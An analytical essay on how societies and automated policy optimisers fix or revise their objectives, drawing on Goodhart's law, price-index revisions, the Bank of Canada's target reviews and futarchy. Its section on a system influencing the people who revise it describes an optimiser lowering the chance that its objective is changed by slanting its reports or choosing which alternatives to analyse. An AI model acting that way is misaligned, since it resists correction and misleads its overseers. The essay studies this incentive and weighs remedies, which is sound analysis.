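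One argument against entrenching values is that people have often been wrong about right and wrong. If the governments of 1800 had been able to fix their values forever, many would have made slavery permanent. John Stuart Mill argued for liberty partly on the grounds that people who may be mistaken should leave room to change their minds. Preventing change can also wrong living people by taking away their freedom to decide what kind of person to become.

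One reply is that only our views about *means* should change, and that nobody who cares about suffering should want to stop caring about it. On this view, people should work out their most basic values and protect them from change. But people aren't good at telling which of their values are basic. Many defenders of slavery thought they were protecting a moral order, and they would have counted that order among their basic values.

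When a society permanently entrenches an objective, it decides far more than when it entrenches a right, because an objective ranks every option while a right only rules out a few. For example, "The road-charge system may never publish where anyone drives" is a safer permanent rule than "maximise this index". Some rights, such as free speech and the vote, also protect the means of changing other things. Forethought suggests that an institution might resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection.

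Protecting a right can still count as stagnation. Suppose most residents come to want a small religious group banned from the main square, but a constitutional right prevents it. The ban may score higher when everyone's present values are added up, and repealing the right would make it possible. The city would still be justified in keeping the right. A policy optimiser designed to avoid stagnation whatever the consequences would remove the protection just when the group needed it.

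## How a fixed objective can be revised

A society that doesn't want to entrench its objective needs a way to change it. The right change depends on what has gone wrong. The same road-charge index might need better sensors, a different formula or new weights.

### Three reasons to revise

An indicator can stop measuring what it used to because people act on it. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers use it for control, a principle now called Goodhart's law. Growth in the money supply had seemed to predict inflation, so in 1980 the British government set a target of 7–11% growth in a broad measure of money. This measure grew much faster than that, yet inflation fell from about 18% in 1980 to under 5% in 1983. Financial deregulation also helped to break the link.

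The psychologist Donald Campbell made the related claim in 1976 that the more a society relies on a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was supposed to monitor. Atlanta's schools are a well-known case of Campbell's law. The district put heavy pressure on teachers to raise test scores, and in 2011 state investigators reported cheating at 44 of the 56 schools they examined. Some teachers had erased wrong answers and filled in the right ones. Many of Atlanta's scores were false, unlike the British money figures, which were accurate but no longer predicted inflation.

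Changing conditions can also alter what an indicator means, even if nobody is trying to influence it. In 2016 Ireland's statistics office reported that gross domestic product (GDP) had grown by 26% in 2015. Multinational companies had moved valuable assets such as patents to Ireland, largely for tax reasons, and the income from them counted as Irish output. The office had followed the international rules, but Irish households were nowhere near 26% better off. The office has since published a modified measure of national income that removes much of this distortion.

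Finally, what people want may change. Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics* gives the example of gig workers whose main worry is an unstable income. If a platform steadied their pay, they might care more about something else, and a system that kept smoothing their pay would be working on a problem they no longer had.

### Why the indicator can't show which reason applies

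Suppose three cities each have a travel index based on main-road speeds. Each index has been 80 for years, and residents used to value the result at 80 too.

| City | What changed | Index | Value to residents | Suitable repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Drivers avoid the charge by using streets without sensors | 80 | 40 | Measure those streets |
| B | Half the commuters now work from home | 80 | 40 | Count the people who benefit |
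| C | Residents care half as much about speed | 80 | 40 | Lower the weight on travel |

The index is the same in all three cities, so no analysis of it could distinguish the cities. A satisfaction survey would show that something was wrong, but not what. If *a* is the benefit residents get per point of the index and *w* is how much they value each unit of benefit, the survey measures 80 × *a* × *w*. A result of 40 fits *a* = 0.5 and *w* = 1 just as well as *a* = 1 and *w* = 0.5.

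To tell them apart, a city needs evidence from outside the index. It could count cars on the side streets and trips per resident, and ask residents to choose between described outcomes, such as a faster street and a quieter one. Comparing the city with a similar one that measures speed but doesn't base a charge on it would help show whether the targeting caused the problem. Without this evidence, the city would be guessing at the repair. City C, for example, could put sensors on every side street without making its residents any happier.

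### How statisticians revise public indicators

A consumer price index averages price changes, weighted by what households spend on each item. People's spending changes, so the weights go out of date. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics updated its weights about once a decade until 2002, then every two years, and has updated them every year since 2023. In 1996 a commission led by the economist Michael Boskin estimated that the American index overstated inflation by 1.1 percentage points a year, partly because it was slow to include new products and to reflect people switching away from things that had become expensive. Because an error of that size compounds, a pension linked to the index would be about 12% too high after ten years.

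The Human Development Index, which the United Nations publishes to compare countries, combines life expectancy, education and income. In 2010 its designers adopted new measures of education and income, and replaced the ordinary average of the three scores with a geometric mean, the cube root of their product. A country with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 has an ordinary average of 0.70 but a geometric mean of 0.62, so it drops below a country that scores 0.65 on all three. The change was meant to stop a high score in one area from fully making up for a low score in another. But the economist Martin Ravallion pointed out that it also greatly reduced the implicit weight on life expectancy in poor countries. In such a country, a little economic growth could raise the index even if life expectancy fell.

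A change of weights alone can reverse a ranking of places, as it did with the road charges. Suppose a government scores two regions on health and income and sends extra money to the one with the lower index:

| Region | Health | Income | Index with equal weights | Index with 60% on health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 80 | 50 | 65 | 68 |
| South | 60 | 75 | 67.5 | 66 |

With equal weights, North gets the money. With 60% on health, South gets it, although nobody's health or wealth has changed in either region. The ranking reverses when the weight on health passes 56%. If the government doesn't recalculate earlier years with the new weights, a newspaper could easily report the reversal as a decline in South.

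Revisions of national accounts can be much larger. In 2013 the United States began counting research and development as investment, among other changes to its accounts, which together raised measured GDP for 2012 by 3.6%. In 2014 Nigeria replaced its base year of 1990 with 2010, and its estimated GDP for 2013 rose by 89%, overtaking South Africa's. A debt equal to 20% of the old GDP figure was less than 11% of the new one, so a policy optimiser set to keep debt at 20% of GDP would have started borrowing because of a statistical correction. In 2025 the UN Statistical Commission adopted a new international standard, replacing the 2008 version, that treats the depletion of natural resources as a cost of production. Many countries will take several more years to switch to it.

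There are also attempts to reduce reliance on GDP itself. According to the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP's *Counting What Counts* (2026), the UN Secretary-General asked the group in May 2025 for a limited set of indicators to complement GDP. Scoop's *United Nations Proposes New Global Dashboard To Measure Progress Beyond GDP* quotes the complaint behind the request, that GDP was "designed to be a narrow metric of economic output" but came to guide far more than its architects intended. The group's proposal, published on 7 May 2026, contains 31 indicators, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. According to a United Nations log (2026), member states were still discussing the scope of their own negotiations at the end of June.

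The proposal is a dashboard, so someone would have to choose weights for its measures before a policy optimiser could maximise it. I think this helps public debate, because a single index makes it easy to forget that someone chose the weights.

Companies can change the objective of a running system much faster. Partnership on AI describes how Facebook changed the goal of its News Feed team around the start of 2018, from showing people relevant content to encouraging "meaningful social interactions". The company surveyed thousands of users about which interactions were meaningful and trained its ranking system to predict the answers. A related change to its videos cut the time people spent on Facebook by about 5%, or 50 million hours a day. But Facebook published no evaluation of whether people were better off, and it hadn't asked users to choose the goal.

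### Scheduled reviews and expiry dates

The Bank of Canada's *Renewing Canada's monetary policy framework* explains that the bank and the federal government review their agreement on Canada's inflation target every five years. In November 2026 they kept the target at 2%, the middle of a range from 1% to 3%, for the period from January 2027 to December 2031.

Fixed dates make it harder to move a target just because the bank has missed it. Canadian inflation peaked at 8.1% in 2022, when the previous agreement still had more than four years to run. A government that could raise the target at any time would have been tempted to do so, and the public might then have expected higher inflation (the time inconsistency problem). Even at the latest renewal, inflation had just reached 3.1%, slightly above the range (Lord, 2026, *Bank of Canada keeps 2% inflation target in mandate renewal*).

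The review did change other things. The Bank of Canada (2021) had stated that it and the government were jointly responsible for "promoting maximum sustainable employment". Head Topics' *Bank of Canada Adjusts Inflation Metrics to Support 2 Per Cent Target* reports that the 2026 agreement drops the references to employment and climate change. The bank is also returning to CPIX, a measure of underlying inflation that it used from 2001 to 2016. CPIX leaves out eight groups of items, including petrol and mortgage interest. The target still applies to the full price index, which includes mortgage interest. As Libnanews' *Canada* notes, mortgage interest can rise when the bank raises rates, so the bank's main tool against inflation can push up part of the index it is trying to lower.

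A review can also reveal problems that the indicator doesn't. In the bank's public consultation, many Canadians said the price index didn't match the prices they saw in the shops. CityNews' *Public support is strong for two per cent inflation target* (2026) reports that this mismatch had reduced their trust in the index and, as a result, in the bank. The same consultation found strong support for the 2% target, so these people seem to have wanted a better measure or a better explanation rather than a different goal.

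When people can't agree on a new objective, an ordinary review usually leaves the old one in place, but an expiry clause ends it unless enough people vote to keep it. For example, the American ban on assault weapons ended in 2004, ten years after it began, because Congress did not renew it, so its opponents didn't have to win a vote to repeal it.

Suppose 40% of a city council wants to keep the present road-charge index, 35% wants more weight on clean air and 25% wants to add noise. Each group votes only for its own first choice. With a review, the present index survives although 60% of the council wants something else. With an expiry clause, no index wins a majority and the system shuts down, even if every councillor would rather have any of the three than none. Expiry prevents an objective from surviving through neglect, but it gives a lot of power to anyone who prefers the fallback. The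 city would have to decide in advance whether a shutdown freezes the charge at its last level or cuts it to zero.

### Voting on values and betting on policies

Futarchy separates the choice of objective from the choice of policy. In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2007), the economist Robin Hanson proposes that elected representatives define and oversee the measurement of national welfare, while betting markets determine which policies would raise it.

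The markets use bets that are called off if their condition isn't met. Suppose welfare runs from 0 to 1, and the government is considering a new bus network.

1. One market trades an asset that will pay $1 times measured welfare, but only if the government builds the network. Otherwise every trader gets their money back.
2. A second market trades the same asset on the condition that the government doesn't build it.
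3. If the price is $0.64 in the first market and $0.61 in the second, traders expect welfare to be 0.03 higher with the network.
4. If the gap is clear and lasts long enough, the proposal becomes law. The bets on not building are called off, and the others pay out once the official agencies have measured welfare.

Someone who thinks the market is wrong can profit by correcting it, so people with good information have a reason to act on what they know. Hanson suggests, as an example, charging $100,000 to make a proposal and paying back ten times that amount if the proposal passes.

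His design also allows for mistakes in the objective. A market can veto a proposal if traders clearly expect it to lower welfare *as the government will define it a year later*. Suppose the road-charge index leaves out noise, and someone proposes letting lorries into the centre at night. The proposal would raise today's index from 60 to 62. But if traders expect the council to add noise to the index next year, and expect the lorries to lower that version from 60 to 57, the market can veto the proposal. The system can therefore respond to a revision before it happens, if traders can predict it.

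Markets are not allowed to approve proposals that substantially change how welfare is measured. Traders are paid according to measured welfare, so they would favour a policy that made the measure easier to raise. Elected representatives therefore keep control of the definition, and courts would reject definitions designed to enact a specific policy, such as one that awards a huge score for building a particular road.

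### What the trials found

In *Futarchy*, Hanson calls the system an untried form of government, but some online organisations have tested it on smaller decisions. In 2025 Optimism, which runs a blockchain network, compared futarchy with its usual grants council. Each method chose five of the same 22 projects to receive grants. The grants were meant to increase the value of assets deposited on the network over 84 days.

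Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports that the market's choices brought in about $32.5 million more than the council's. But two of the five choices were the same, and most of the difference came from one project that the council had ranked sixth, one point short of selection. The market also picked the worst performer. A council member objected that the council had been given only a list of names, but Optimism replied that the council had been free to run its normal process.

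The market was much worse at predicting amounts. Its forecasts for its five projects totalled about $239 million, but the projects added about $31 million. The 430 participants bet play money, so they lost nothing by exaggerating, and some of the projects' supporters may have been bidding to win the grants. The market's top choice, with a predicted gain of $59 million, stayed at zero, apparently because of confusion about what the measure counted, even though the measure was simple and was defined on the page where people placed their bets.

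Other evidence is thinner. Galaxy's *The State of Onchain Futarchy* reports $2.26 million of trading on the MetaDAO platform after May 2024, at an average of about $219 a trade. Weidener and Shilina (2025) replayed past decisions of VitaDAO, a group that funds research, and found that futarchy would have favoured the same outcomes every time. The replay was a simulation with no real traders, and matching the group's old decisions doesn't show that futarchy would make better ones.

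### Do the prices answer the right question?

A government needs to know what a policy would *cause*. Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that called-off bets don't reveal this, and gives an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B either always lands heads (59% chance) or always lands tails (41% chance). The coin with the higher market price is flipped, and bets on it pay $1 if it lands heads.

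A is the better choice on present information. But suppose everyone will find out which kind of coin B is before the market closes. Someone who buys B at $0.90 makes 10 cents if it always lands heads. If it always lands tails, its price collapses, A is flipped instead and the buyer gets a refund. The buyer can't lose either way, so B's price rises far above A's. When a blogger ran this as a real market, B's price did the same until traders learned which kind of coin it was.

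Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agrees that such prices are misleading, but says the problem arises only when new information appears after the price is set and before the decision. He would let insiders trade, announce the time of a decision shortly before making it, and treat "wait" as a separate option. Making some decisions at random would also work. These remedies answer the coin example well, but they would be harder to apply to a tax reform, because new information keeps arriving, officials may not want to reveal what they know, and few voters would accept a tax reform chosen at random.

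Traders may also try to manipulate decision markets. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a result by Othman and Sandholm that in some of these markets, a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision can profit by causing the worse option to win. Hanson argues that traders who push a price for political reasons lose money to better-informed traders, which attracts more informed traders to the market. But their presence doesn't remove the incentive that Othman and Sandholm identified.

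For a policy optimiser, futarchy's more important limit is its reliance on the measure of welfare. Hanson accepts that markets would favour policies that raise the measurement error as readily as policies that raise real welfare. He replies that any government that learns from crude statistics has this problem, and that a broad measure could include rough estimates of things like the beauty of city centres. Both points are fair, but the better markets are at finding profitable policies, the more thoroughly they will exploit whatever the measure leaves out. *Futarchy vs. Predictocracy* also concedes that legislators would make errors in defining welfare. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) warns that a handful of people might set the values in practice, even if a routine vote approved them.

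Values and beliefs can also be hard to separate. A resident may want a high weight on traffic speed because they believe fast roads create jobs. If that belief is wrong, they have voted for the wrong objective, and no market will correct the mistake.

### Who revises the revision rule?

To choose the best objective as well as the best policy, the system needs a standard for comparing objectives.

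The road-charge index from the beginning put a weight of 0.7 on travel and scored the low charge 68 and the high charge 63. If someone proposes a weight of 0.5, which would make the system switch to the high charge, the system rejects the proposal because the switch loses 5 points on the present index. In general, if a policy already has the highest possible score under the present objective, no new objective can lead to a policy that scores higher under it. The system might accept a revision that corrected its data or made its search more efficient, but never one meant to change what it optimises for.

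Judging each proposal by its own standard is no better. The switch comes out ahead on the new index, by 65 to 60, but an index that gave every policy 100 points would score even higher by its own standard.

The system could instead choose the revision that residents are most likely to approve of in a vote three years later. Their future approval is then its real objective. If that is a bad standard, perhaps because it rewards good publicity, somebody has to revise it, and the system needs another standard to judge that revision. However many standards are added, the system still needs one that it doesn't choose.

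A rule can apply to itself, as when a country uses its amendment procedure to change that procedure. Similarly, in Hanson's design, a cautious basic rule that requires prices to differ for a year before a policy is approved could be used to approve a faster rule that requires only a week. But the basic rule must first be chosen some other way, and voters keep control of the definition of welfare.

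If people control the final rule for revising the objective, the speed of that rule limits how well the whole system can adapt. The Bank of Canada published the results of its consultation in June 2026. The new agreement will take effect about half a year later and last five years, so the answers will be about three years old on average while it is in force. Changing interest rates more often can't shorten this lag. If people's values shifted steadily, a system that adjusted its policy every minute would still aim, on average, at what they wanted about three years earlier.

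### When the system can influence the people who revise it

Measured by the present index, changing the weights would lower the score by 5 points a month, or 300 points over five years. Suppose the council has a 50% chance of approving the change. If the system could lower that chance to 40%, it would gain 30 points on average, so it would have reason to sacrifice up to 30 points to do so. It would have this incentive even without an instinct for self-preservation, as long as it planned far enough ahead and had some way of affecting the vote.

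The earlier loops gradually changed people's values, but the system might not have to do that to influence a revision of its objective. It could report the drawbacks of a revision in more detail than the benefits, or choose which alternatives to analyse. Human institutions have similar opportunities. The Bank of Canada researched the questions for its own review and ran the consultation. Advisor.ca's *Bank of Canada inflation target won’t change in 2026 mandate review* reports that the governor ruled out a new target before the year of the renewal had begun. He may well have been right, and the elected government still had to agree. But a review is a weak test of an institution's objective when that institution supplies most of the evidence.

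One remedy is to give other people control of the evidence. Hanson suggests having several agencies measure the same thing and taking the median of their measurements, so that corrupting one agency has little effect on the result. A council could also pay an independent group to argue for a different objective at every review.

Another remedy is to compensate the system. If it received 5 extra points a month after the revision, it would gain nothing by preventing the revision. The calculation has to be accurate, though, since 6 points would give the system a reason to encourage the revision. A system that is indifferent to the revision also has no reason to warn the council if the review is based on bad data.

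### What a slow rule protects, and what it costs

In 1950 Australia's parliament banned the Communist Party, but the High Court struck down the law. The government then needed a constitutional amendment, which requires a majority nationally and in at least four of the six states. Early polls in 1951 showed more than 70% of voters in favour. During the campaign, opponents argued that a government could use the new power against other groups, and by the vote in September support had fallen to 49.4%. The slow procedure gave voters time to reconsider a change they would probably have approved in a quick vote.

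The United States had the opposite experience with child labour. Congress restricted it in 1916 and again in 1919, but the Supreme Court struck down both laws. The 1920 census counted more than a million working children aged 10 to 15. In 1924 Congress proposed a constitutional amendment, which needed the approval of 36 states, but only 28 ratified it. A lasting federal law came in 1938, when a child who was ten in 1916 was 32. State laws protected some children in the meantime, but many permanently lost years of schooling.

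A government could reduce this drawback by making some revisions faster than others. Statisticians might replace a faulty sensor within days, while changing the weights would require a public review and removing a basic right would require an even slower process. Canada already does part of this. It has changed its preferred measures of underlying inflation twice since 2001 but kept its target at 2%. But somebody has to decide which revisions are merely technical. The new formula for the Human Development Index looked technical, but it changed how much a year of life counts in a poor country.
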